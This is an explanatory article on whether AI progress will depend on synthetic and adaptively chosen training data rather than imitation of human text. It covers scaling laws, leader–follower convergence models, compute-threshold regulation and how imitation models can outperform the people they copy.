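# Whether AI progress will come to depend on synthetic and adaptively chosen training data rather than human imitation

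## What is the difference between how well a model learns and what it learns?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Developers build one by adjusting a neural network's internal numbers until it is good at predicting a very large body of writing, much of it from the web. Language models first improved mainly because developers did this at ever larger scale. Developers now also train models on problems that programs generate and exercises that software picks to suit the model, and they reward answers that an automatic checker accepts. Many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate from the earlier period, when models were trained to imitate a fixed body of human work. Whether those forecasts still apply depends on how much progress comes to rely on the newer kinds of data, and on whether those data can teach skills that no human text contains.

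### The basic terms

A model trained on text learns mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Given "She put the kettle on the", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure compares those probabilities with the token the writer used. Predicting well takes more than spelling and grammar. The machine-learning researcher Minqi Jiang pointed out in *Software²* (The Gradient, 2023), an essay for general readers, that internet text includes translations, summaries, computer code and explanations of jokes, so a model that predicts all of it has to learn the structure of each.

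Loss is the average penalty for wrong predictions, and lower is better. The penalty for one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the writer's next word was "stove" and the model had given "stove" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69. At a probability of 0.1 it is 2.30. The average never reaches zero, because the writer could just as well have put "hob". Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, write the loss as a sum of two parts:

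L = H(p₀) + D(p₀ ‖ p)

Here p₀ is the true distribution of the text and p is the model's predicted distribution. H(p₀) is the text's inherent unpredictability, which training cannot reduce. D(p₀ ‖ p) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is the reducible loss, the part that better training can lower.

The training distribution is the mix of examples a model trains on, defined by how often each kind appears. A mix of 70% web pages, 20% code files and 10% books is one distribution, and swapping the shares of web pages and code gives another. Imitation means training a model to predict or reproduce what people wrote or did. The main case is next-token prediction on human text, and another is training a program to copy the moves of chess masters.

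Synthetic data are examples that a model, a simulator or another program produces, such as a million multiplication problems and answers generated by a short script. Adaptively chosen data are examples that a person or program selects or generates according to what the model can currently do. For example, the script might move from two-digit to four-digit problems once the model gets the two-digit ones right. Data can have either property without the other. A million problems generated in advance are synthetic but not adaptive, while a tutor who picks textbook exercises based on a pupil's last mistakes is adapting material that people wrote.

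In reinforcement learning, a model learns to reach a goal by trial and error. For example, the model attempts a multiplication problem, a checker multiplies the numbers, and the training procedure makes successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model a worked answer.

### Equal fit, different skills

As long as the target p₀ stays the same, progress means that D shrinks and the model fits p₀ more closely. How well models learn can then be ranked on a single scale. What a model learns depends on p₀ itself, and models trained on different p₀ cannot be compared on that scale. A loss of 2.0 on one mix of examples and a loss of 2.0 on another measure distance from different targets, and two models that each fit their own training data almost perfectly may be able to do quite different things.

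Suppose two students in different classes each score 90% on their own class's tests. One has studied old exam papers with earlier candidates' answers. The other has spent the year working on new problems, with a marker who can tell whether a solution works. They have learned different skills despite their equal scores. The second student may solve a kind of problem that no earlier candidate solved, but may also write poor essays, because the marker could only check answers that are plainly right or wrong.

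Good experimental evidence supports the general point, at least within ordinary text. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) trained models of two very different designs, Llama and Mamba, on several large text collections. They added public models and analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). For each checkpoint, they compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to nine sets of test questions, on topics such as common sense and school science. Models trained on the same text fell on nearly the same curve, regardless of size and largely regardless of design, so two models with equal loss on general text also did about equally well on the tests. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicate passages from one collection shifted it a little.

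In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) build a research method on this regularity. They argue that loss fully captures capability when the data is held fixed, so researchers can compare model designs by loss alone. They tested two arrangements of the same network, at sizes up to 134 million parameters, and found that models with equal loss had similar accuracy on several tasks, whichever arrangement they used. The relationship doesn't hold when the data changes, so they restrict the method to what they call model-centric research. Because they take the regularity largely from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, their study applies it and checks it modestly, but hardly confirms it independently.

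Both studies show that the mix of text matters when loss is equal, but neither tested reinforcement learning or tasks that a model sets itself. Moving from text to problems with checked answers would probably matter more, though these experiments do not measure how much more.

### Learning what data to learn from

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, approach the question through data collection. They object that supervised learning, which fits a model to given examples, assumes a finite data set collected once. Such a set is incomplete, because there is no end to the facts about the world, and it is stationary, so it becomes outdated. Their running example is a virtual assistant that talks with users and navigates websites. If its developers train it on a fixed collection of conversations, it soon falls behind events and even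 changes in the language.

Jiang and colleagues argued that standard reinforcement learning has the same problem, because the simulator takes the place of the data set. Exploring a simulator thoroughly changes how often and in what order an agent encounters situations, but the agent never encounters one that the simulator cannot produce. They therefore distinguished prioritized training, which selects the most useful examples from an existing stock, from active collection, which finds or makes new ones. They thought the field had neglected active collection.

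Letting a model retrain on whatever its own use happens to bring in does not solve this. In their example the assistant finds good deals on Amazon, so it visits Amazon more often, gathers more Amazon pages and trains on those. In the end it visits no other shop. Formally, the model's parameters θ settle at a point θ* where

θ* = arg min_θ E_{Z∼D(θ*)} [L(Z, θ)]

θ* gives the lowest average loss on the data Z that the model's own behaviour generates, so retraining on that data doesn't change the model. Judged by how well it learns, this assistant has nothing left to improve, but it has learned about only one shop.

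They propose continually searching the space of possible tasks. A task has high learning potential if the learner does not yet fully succeed at it, can improve on it efficiently, and would not pick up habits that conflict with other tasks. (In Jiang's example of conflict, sums are given in different number bases without saying which base applies, so 2 + 2 has several right answers.) The paper's search criterion adds a bonus for tasks unlike those already found and a penalty for straying too far from seed tasks that people care about. Without that penalty, the search can end up finding mostly puzzles that are learnable but useless. Synthetic data are one source among several in this scheme, alongside fresh human demonstrations and records of real use.

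Jiang's essay forecast that AI research was about to move from "learning from data" to "learning what data to learn from", and that investment would shift from designing models towards designing processes that generate data. He credited the idea to earlier work by Jürgen Schmidhuber on "artificial curiosity" and by Jeff Clune on AI that generates AI. The 2022 paper is a position paper about a hypothetical assistant, so it gives reasons to expect that active collection would help but doesn't establish by how much.

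### The era of experience

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, went further in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025). They wrote that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level but "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important topics. They argued that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong model. They also argued that human data cannot contain new theorems or scientific breakthroughs, because these lie outside existing human knowledge.

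They instead want data that improve as the agent gets stronger, and they think only the agent's own interaction with an environment can supply such data. They reject any static procedure for producing synthetic data because a strong learner would soon outgrow it.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" also argues that the source of the reward matters. If an expert judges an agent's proposal before anyone has tried it, the agent cannot discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. The paper therefore recommends "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action, such as a person's report of whether a cake tasted good rather than an expert's rating of the recipe. The same argument applies to habits of thought. An agent trained on the reasoning of people 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and only contact with the world would correct it.

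Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that software can check. It started from about a hundred thousand proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with the checking system. In 2024 it reached the silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This supports the essay in a domain where checking is exact and attempts take little time or money. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports that the particle physicist Kyle Cranmer, on a panel with Silver, said the method can work well when experiments are fast and practically free, but that work with a physical system takes time and money. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* raised the separate difficulty of problems with no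 clear right or wrong answer.

AlphaProof also needed its hundred thousand human proofs to begin with. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this kind of mixture in a footnote to their essay, where they say that experience and human data are not exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience and people are part of that experience. But they give no figure or citation for their claim that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing."

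### "Not how well but what"

The wording of this distinction comes from a July 2025 paper by Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, three researchers at MIT. Most of the paper builds a mathematical model in which cheap language models gradually catch up with expensive ones trained on the same text. The cheap ones catch up because all of them approach the same fixed distribution of human text, which takes a limited set of abilities to predict. The sixth section discusses where the mathematical model might fail. Powerful AI systems can do more than imitate people, and the researchers expect reinforcement learning and synthetic data to drastically change the distributions these systems learn, so that it is "no longer a question of how well AIs are learning but what they ...".

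The next sentence matters to anyone citing the passage, because in it Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain about their own model where AI systems train on adaptively chosen data or on their own synthetic data. The whole discussion is one paragraph with no equation or experiment, and it gives no source for the statement that AI systems can far exceed humans. It marks a limit of the forecast and proves nothing about what happens beyond it. *AI*, a research brief on the paper from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026), is more careful on this point and makes the claim conditional: if AI systems learn skills that humans lack, the question becomes what they are learning.

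The formula for loss shows why this is uncertain. The paper compares a cheap model with an expensive one by subtracting one loss from the other. H(p₀) cancels, leaving the difference in how well they fit a shared target. If the expensive model trains on problems that the cheap one never sees, there is no shared target and the subtraction has no clear meaning. The three have since worked on such data themselves. Jayson Lynch's page at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy lists their March 2026 working paper, with two other co-authors, on improving a model's reasoning through adversarial self-play (games between copies of a model) without human-curated data.

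### Three claims that often run together

Discussions of this subject tend to mix three logically separate claims: that human text is running out, that imitation cannot exceed human skill, and that training on other kinds of data can. Silver and Sutton make all three within about a page, and the claims are easy to misread as steps of a single argument.

The claim that human text is running out is about quantity. Text could run out while a model trained on all of it still outperforms every individual writer, because no person has read as much. Text could also run out and synthetic data could be a poor substitute, in which case progress would slow and nothing would replace the missing text.

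The claim that imitation cannot exceed human skill is about the training method. An endless supply of text would not change whether the claim is true, because the added text would only show what people can do. Silver and Sutton themselves say only that imitation "likely" cannot exceed human skill.

Data other than human examples can take a system beyond human ability even when human text is plentiful. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and found new strategies in chess and Go. Its success did not depend on how many human games were left to study. The example leaves open whether imitation could have reached the same strength by another route, and whether the result extends to tasks that have no final score.

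Jiang and colleagues' argument depends on none of the three. They object to any fixed source of data, regardless of who or what produced it, and their objection would apply equally to an enormous synthetic data set that nobody updates.

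## Why do gains shrink when models imitate a fixed body of human text?

When every developer trains on the same human text, each increase in computing power improves prediction by less than the one before. Gundlach and colleagues concluded from this that a developer with a small, constant budget could eventually build AI models nearly as good as the best in the world. In their model, this happens even if the leading developers keep multiplying their spending every year.

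### How loss falls with computing power

To find out how loss depends on scale, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fit a curve to the results. Most later work uses a curve from a 2022 study by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, which researchers call Chinchilla after the model it introduced. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give it as

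L(N, D) = 406.4/N^0.339 + 410.7/D^0.285 + 1.69

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of training tokens. The fraction with N shrinks as the network grows, and the fraction with D shrinks as the amount of training text grows. The 1.69 stays the same in both cases. It is an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is, though Pearce and Song note that such a floor can also reflect limits of the learning method.

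Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a given amount of computation has to choose between a larger network and more text. If the developer always picks the best split, the two fractions combine into a single power of the total computation C. Gundlach and colleagues round the result to

L(C) = 1070 C^−0.155 + 1.7

with C in FLOP (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that chips perform). The part with C in it is the reducible loss. Halving it takes almost 90 times as much computation, and the next halving takes another factor of 90 while removing only half as much loss.

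Researchers still disagree about how fast returns diminish, but returns diminish on all of the curves discussed here. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data in 2024 and got an exponent of 0.178 and a floor of 1.82. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had reported an exponent of only 0.057 in 2020. Pearce and Song traced most of that difference to the 2020 study's small models, its way of counting parameters and its use of a curve without a floor. When they simulated those choices on the Chinchilla curve, they got an exponent of about 0.07. *Skaling* (2026) proposes another way to combine N and D, and at the scale of the largest models its best ratio of text to parameters differs from Chinchilla's by a factor of 100.

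### A leader and a thousand-dollar developer

Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who both start with 1,000 dollars, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. Every year, better hardware gives each of them 1.4 times as many operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by these gains. The follower keeps its budget at 1,000 dollars, so its effective compute grows by 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year, which brings its growth to 14 times a year. (The 3.57 is the fivefold yearly growth in training computation between 2010 and 2022, divided by the 1.4 that hardware accounts for.)

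Both begin with a reducible loss of 1070 × (10^20)^−0.155, or 0.85. Each year the follower keeps 3.92^−0.155 = 0.809 of its reducible loss, and the leader keeps 14^−0.155 = 0.664. After t years the gap between them is

gap(t) = 0.85 × (0.809^t − 0.664^t)

| Year | Leader's budget | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
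| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 |

The leader halves its reducible loss every 1.7 years and the follower every 3.3 years, so the gap between them widens at first. After 3.3 years, the leader has so little reducible loss left that the follower improves by more each year, and the gap narrows even though the leader's budget keeps growing rapidly.

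Gundlach and colleagues estimate that $1,000 was last enough for a leading model in about 2017, so year 10 corresponds to 2027. The last row is unrealistic, since it has one developer spending about as much as the whole world produces in a year, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The researchers also tried a version in which growth slows or stops after five years, and the gap changed little.

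Changing the exponent affects the timing of the gap more than its shape. The gap peaks after 2.9 years with the refitted exponent of 0.178, and after about nine years (the paper rounds this to ten) with Kaplan's 0.057. Whatever the exponent, the peak is about 24% of the starting reducible loss, because its relative height depends only on the growth rates. The check with Kaplan's exponent is a bit artificial, however, because Gundlach and colleagues used it in a formula with a loss floor, while Kaplan's team fitted it without one.

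One of the paper's tests expresses a gap in loss, such as 0.09, as the number of tokens of human writing an ideal observer would need to see to decide which of two models predicts the text better, with a 5% chance of error. The expected number is 2.65 divided by the gap, which gives 13 tokens at the peak, 30 at year 10 and about 220 at year 20. The observer would need fewer on specialised text.

### Why common skills come first

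The loss law describes a curve but doesn't explain it. Gundlach and colleagues take their explanation from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which supposes that predicting text breaks down into separate skills, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. One quantum might be continuing a numbered list, and another recalling a particular fact.

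Some skills help with a great many tokens and others with hardly any. Suppose a skill lowers the penalty by 2 wherever it applies. If it applies to one token in a thousand, learning it lowers the average loss by 0.002. If it applies to one token in a billion, the gain is 0.000000002. Training should therefore produce the common skills first. Michaud and colleagues assume that the k-th most common skill applies with probability

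p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

so that frequency falls steadily down the list. If each skill is worth the same wherever it applies, a model with the first n skills has a reducible loss equal to the combined frequency of all the skills it still lacks, times that value. The sum works out to be proportional to n^−α, which is a power law like the one in the fitted curves. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the network and the loss falls as a power of network size.

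The total improvement available from learning every ability is finite, and a model gains most of it early. Gundlach and colleagues describe the set of abilities as limited, but the mathematics allows it to be infinite.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial problem that they built to fit it. In each of 500 small tasks, a network had to determine whether three positions in a 100-bit string held an odd or even number of ones. Each task used its own randomly chosen positions, and the tasks' frequencies followed a power law. The network's error on any single task stayed flat and then dropped abruptly, but its average error over all 500 fell smoothly. Larger networks and networks trained on more data solved more tasks, roughly in order of frequency.

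The evidence from language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted confidently and correctly, based on how similarly the model's parameters influenced each prediction. Many groups looked like recognizable skills, such as incrementing a number in a sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of −1.24, compared with an expected −1.08, and the researchers put the uncertainty of their method at 0.2 or more. On most tokens, the loss fell gradually across several model sizes, whereas the simplest version of the theory predicts a single drop. This could be because most tokens draw on several skills at once, but the researchers acknowledged that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

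Later work has kept the idea of discrete skills but disputed the order in which models learn them, which probably depends on more than frequency. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares the quantization model with a "domino" model, in which loss improves at the same rate with network size as with training time. The domino model seems to fit published results better, though the paper doesn't claim that it fully describes scaling either. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) surveys studies in which models learn simple skills before the composite skills built from them, and in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill.

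If a skill has a frequency of zero, meaning that it makes no passage of the text easier to predict, then learning it doesn't lower the loss. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on a model to learn the skill, however much computation is used. A model might still pick it up as a by-product of learning other skills, but the quantization model leaves this out because it treats skills as independent.

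Rare skills are another problem for the convergence argument. By year 10 the leader has used 336,000 times as much raw computation as the follower. On the Chinchilla curve, the optimal network for that much computation has about 350 times as many parameters, and if skills grow in proportion to parameters, the leader has about 350 times as many skills. This calculation combines two simplified models and is only a rough illustration, but it suggests that a loss gap of 0.09 could hide a very large number of abilities that ordinary text rarely requires. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of elementary arithmetic. Few tokens in a corpus depend on it, but a model needs the rules of arithmetic to predict those tokens well.

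### What depends on the text staying the same

Some parts of the gap formula, such as the budget and the number of operations a dollar buys, don't depend on the training data. But the floor of 1.7 is specific to one kind of text. For a collection of multiplication problems, the floor for the answers would be zero, because each question determines its answer.

The constants 1070 and 0.155 also come from fits to particular text. Pearce and Song mention work by Xiao Bi and colleagues that found slightly different coefficients for different text collections, with cleaner text favouring larger networks. Even the factor of 2.8 for better algorithms measures how much less computation is needed to reach a given level of performance, so it depends on a common standard of performance, which doesn't exist if the leader trains on tasks that the follower never sees.

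In the quantization model, new data change the skill frequencies p_k. Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples to learn a skill that occurs once in a billion tokens of human writing. It would need a trillion tokens of ordinary text to learn that skill. If the developer can write a program that produces 1,000 suitable exercises, the model can learn the skill straight away, before thousands of others that are more common in books and web pages. The same is true of a skill that human text doesn't exercise at all. But *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) argues, in its own derivation from the quantization model, that repeated passes over one corpus create no new rare skills, so the amount of unique text limits what even a very large network can learn.

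When data are chosen adaptively, the frequencies also change during training. If a program makes its exercises harder whenever the model succeeds, the loss can stay level for months while the model improves. The loss could also stay level because the model has stopped learning, so it would no longer be enough to tell whether the model is improving.

Returns on the new data may diminish too, perhaps faster than returns on text. The Chinchilla fit simply provides no estimate of how quickly.

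### Evidence from prices, budgets and open models

Gundlach and colleagues looked for convergence in real models using a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. They compared the best model overall with the best model that customers could run for $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had narrowed sharply. This agrees with the part of their theoretical model that covers the cost of running AI models. It assumes that the price of a given level of performance falls ninefold a year, so a customer with a constant budget can run an effectively ninefold larger model each year and can soon afford the best one available.

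That result applies to customers, however, whereas the thousand-dollar developer trains its own model. A cheap model's quality may come from an expensive one, because developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones. Few companies publish their training costs, so the researchers used the number of parameters as a stand-in for training budgets. They found a gap that was constant or growing, but called the data inconclusive. Their model also predicted that the gap would be widest around 2027 for networks with 7 billion parameters, but the largest gap in the MMLU-Pro scores occurred in 2023 and 2024.

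Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the institute's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That is about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points. The one-point change probably means little, since the range of uncertainty around a single model's score is often ten points wide, but these figures show no sign that the gap is closing.

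Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a test of reasoning about furniture assembly on which open models trailed by about seven months. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares when closed and open models first reached each score on 17 benchmarks. The lag was roughly 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 on private ones. The gap had been smallest in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and had grown since. The post suggests that developers of open models either fail to filter test questions out of their training data or train towards the public tests. It also warns that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which would exaggerate the lag.

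These figures don't directly test the convergence model, because the developers of open models are well funded. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. At the paper's rate of hardware progress, that is nearly 3,000 times the compute that $1,000 would buy in 2026. The open-model lag shows how quickly well-funded rivals catch up when much of the field's knowledge circulates freely, but it is weak evidence about whether a developer with a very small budget could do the same.

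### Measures that converge and measures that do not

Even when two developers train on identical data, whether they converge depends on whether we measure the gap in their reducible loss as a difference or a ratio. In the table above, the difference shrinks from 0.088 to 0.012 between year 10 and year 20, while the ratio grows from 7 to about 50.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, worked out when each reading applies. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are among them, so this is partly a correction to their own earlier result. Let P(C) be performance as a function of effective compute, and suppose it never falls as C grows. The follower's compute grows by a factor a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b. The measure converges if

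P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0 as t → ∞

for every a and b greater than 1.

Any measure with an upper limit passes this test, including a benchmark scored from 0 to 100% and loss with its sign reversed. Both developers approach the same limit, and the one who gets near it first has little room left to improve.

For a measure P(C) with no upper limit, Fogelson and colleagues add the mild condition that its rate of growth relative to log log C eventually moves in only one direction. The gap between leader and follower then closes exactly when the measure grows more slowly than log log C, meaning that P(C)/log log C tends to zero. The double logarithm arises because compute grows exponentially. One logarithm turns the leader's compute, b^t C₀, into the straight line t log b + log C₀, and the follower's into a line with a gentler slope. Over time the ratio of the two lines settles at log b/log a,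 and a second logarithm turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. With Gundlach and colleagues' growth rates, the leader's advantage on a measure equal to log log C would settle at 0.66. Anything that grows faster, including log C itself, also leaves a lasting gap. Few quantities that people care about grow more slowly than log log C, so in practice whether the gap closes usually depends on whether the measure has an upper limit.

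The two kinds of measure can be closely related, as error rates and time horizons are. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. The research organisation METR tracks time horizons for leading models. If a task has n steps and a model fails each step independently with probability ε, the model completes half of its tasks when n is about 0.69/ε. The figures below are invented and roughly follow the growth rates in the convergence model, with both developers starting at a 10% error rate.

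| | Error per step | Success on a ten-step task | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, earlier | 1% | 90.4% | 69 |
| Leader, earlier | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 |
| Follower, later | 0.1% | 99.0% | 693 |
| Leader, later | 0.001% | 99.99% | about 69,300 |

On the ten-step task, the gap falls from almost nine percentage points to one. But the gap in the length of task each model can complete grows from about 600 steps to more than 68,000. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants each stretch of work to be correct, so she will see less and less reason to pay for the leading model. The other wants to hand over the longest project he can, and for him the leading model stays well ahead.

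They also ran a stylised projection from METR's trend, starting at the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The follower moves along the same trend at 55% of the leader's speed. Its horizon keeps falling further behind, but its disadvantage on tasks of four minutes, an hour or four hours grows for some years and then disappears. The simple formula makes the strong assumption that steps are independent, when a model that makes one mistake may be more likely to make another, or may correct it.

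In games, two players' win rates against a fixed opponent can converge even as their strengths move further apart. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each player a strength γ, and player i beats player j with probability γ_i/(γ_i + γ_j). Against an opponent of strength 1, a follower of strength 9 wins 90% of the time and a leader of strength 99 wins 99% of the time. If the follower later reaches 99 and the leader 9,999, their win rates against that opponent are 99% and 99.99%, which are the same for most purposes. But the leader's chance of beating the follower rises from about 92% to 99%.

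Experiments with board games suggest that strength keeps growing with computation over a considerable range. Fogelson and colleagues cite Andy Jones (2021) and Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros (2022), who found that the Elo ratings of reinforcement-learning agents in Hex, Connect Four and Pentago rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Elo, the scale that chess players use, is a logarithm of Bradley–Terry strength, so strength rose as a power of computation. Gundlach and colleagues had already cited both studies as a possible exception to convergence, though they noted Neumann and Gros's caveat that returns may diminish again as agents approach perfect play.

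The choice of measure has practical consequences in chess. Engines may keep getting stronger for a long time, but a cheap smartphone can already defeat the world champion. The leading engine is therefore useful in a tournament against other engines but unnecessary for beating human players.

The theorems don't cover direct competition, because the outcome depends on several players' abilities at once. If contracts go to whichever model scores highest, the leader may win every one, even when its advantage is tiny.

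### Changing the measure and changing the data

The convergence argument fails if the measure of performance has no upper limit or if the training distribution changes, but for different reasons. With an unbounded measure, everyone still trains on the same text and the loss law still holds. The leader keeps its advantage without needing a new kind of skill, because small differences in error matter a great deal for long tasks.

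New data can change the curve that relates compute to performance. Fogelson and colleagues assume that one function P turns effective compute into performance for every developer, and they treat better data, like better algorithms, as a multiplier on compute. That is reasonable when better data means cleaner text, but it fits badly when the leader's data cover a skill that the follower's data lack. Suppose an exam tests such a skill and has a maximum score of 100%. The leader approaches 100%, while the follower approaches the score that a model gets without the skill, perhaps 30%, however much compute it has. The gap is permanent even though the exam has a maximum score, because the two developers are on different curves.

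Fogelson and colleagues argue that secrecy about data and methods only slows convergence, as long as some progress reaches the whole field. This argument holds if the shared progress eventually includes whatever the leader's model learned from private data. If the follower can buy or write equivalent exercises, the two developers are back on the same curve, and their scores on a bounded measure converge again. New kinds of training data therefore don't guarantee a lasting lead, and how long a lead lasts depends on how easily others can reproduce the data.

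The board-game agents combine both effects. They generate their own training data by playing, and researchers measure them by playing strength, which has no obvious limit short of perfect play. Their continued improvement is good evidence that gains don't have to shrink when agents learn without imitating humans, but it doesn't show how much of this is due to the data and how much to the measure.

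### Compute thresholds and export controls

Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, which Gundlach and colleagues (2025) gave as 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in the United States. If algorithms improve by a factor of 2.8 a year, a level of performance that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in a little over two years. A fixed threshold would then cover the first models with a dangerous ability but not later ones trained with less computation. Costs fall faster because hardware also improves. If they fall by a factor of 3.92 a year, matching the performance of a $100 million training run would cost about $108,000 five years later.

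Gundlach and colleagues call the years when the leader's advantage is greatest a "governance window", because regulators have only a few companies to deal with and those companies can develop safety procedures before the ability spreads. They add that a small group can also accumulate power during this period.

Export controls on advanced chips raise the same issue between countries. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that if an ability matters only up to a certain level, such as guiding a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, controls delay a rival but don't stop it, as long as the rival's effective compute keeps growing exponentially. When more ability is always better, controls can preserve a lead indefinitely. Many security problems involve both kinds of ability. Finding one software flaw takes only a certain level of skill, while the contest between attackers and defenders depends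 on who is better at the time. Even when the rate of misbehaviour falls, expected harm still rises if the damage per incident grows faster than the rate falls.

If important skills come from special training data, regulating computation becomes less reliable. A modest training run on rare exercises could produce an ability that a much larger run on ordinary text would not. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that regulators may also need to look at data and algorithms, which are easier to copy and harder to count than chips.

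## Can a model trained only on human text outdo the people who wrote it?

In small experiments, models trained only to imitate have outperformed every individual they imitated. Many people still assume that the smartest people who wrote the training text set a ceiling on the model. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 newsletter post, calls this a common argument and tries to refute it. Whether the argument holds depends on which ceiling people mean.

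Suppose a lawyer and a doctor answer a set of questions, half about law and half about medicine. Each gets 90% right in their own field and 50% in the other, so each scores 70% overall. A model that scores 75% beats both of them but is still well below the 90% they would reach together if each answered only the questions in their own field. Even 90% might not be the limit, since some questions may need one fact from the lawyer and another from the doctor.

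The economist Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, lists four standards a model could beat: the average person, the average of everyone's answers, the best single person, and the best person on each question. He thought a model trained to imitate people could easily beat all but the last. He found little clear evidence of superhuman performance, partly because many benchmarks treat human answers as correct and so can't show when a model does better than people.

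### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose several chess players each independently pick the better of two moves 60% of the time. If three of them vote, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, which is the chance that all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). With 11 players the majority is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 players about 98%. The majority does better even though no player has improved, because the players make their mistakes in different positions and those who are wrong are usually outnumbered.

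The vote fails when players share their mistakes. If all 101 players make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 60% of the time. Voting can even lower accuracy. Suppose each player is right 80% of the time in half of the positions and 40% of the time in the other half, which averages 60%. A vote of 101 players is almost always right in the easier half but right only about 2% of the time in the harder half, for a total of about 51%.

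A language model trained on these players' independent choices would learn to give the better move a probability of 60%. Its play then depends on a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the model picks each move with the probability it learned, so it plays the better move 60% of the time, as each player does. Lower temperatures favour the most probable move. In the usual formula, the model raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Odds of 60 to 40 become about 69 to 31 at τ = 0.5 and 98 to 2 at τ = 0.1. Near zero, the model almost always plays the majority's choice.

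Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that the low temperature is necessary in a simple setting. Suppose k experts answer the same questions equally often, and the model fits their answers perfectly. Its probabilities are then the average of theirs, so its expected score R at temperature 1 is

R(model) = [R(expert 1) + … + R(expert k)] / k

A model trained to imitate several experts can outperform the best of them if it samples at low temperature, which favors its most likely answers. If it instead samples answers in the proportions it learned, it only matches the experts' average performance, which can't exceed the best expert's. Low temperature can even let a model outperform a single expert it learned from, if that expert knows the right answers but makes random mistakes.

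They tested this using about a billion chess games from 2023 on the website Lichess. They trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the written moves, without showing them a board or the rules. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300 and another on players up to 1500. To rate the networks, they had them play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

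At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. For the network trained on the weakest players, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players do reasonably well until they blunder, and the vote removes many of their blunders.

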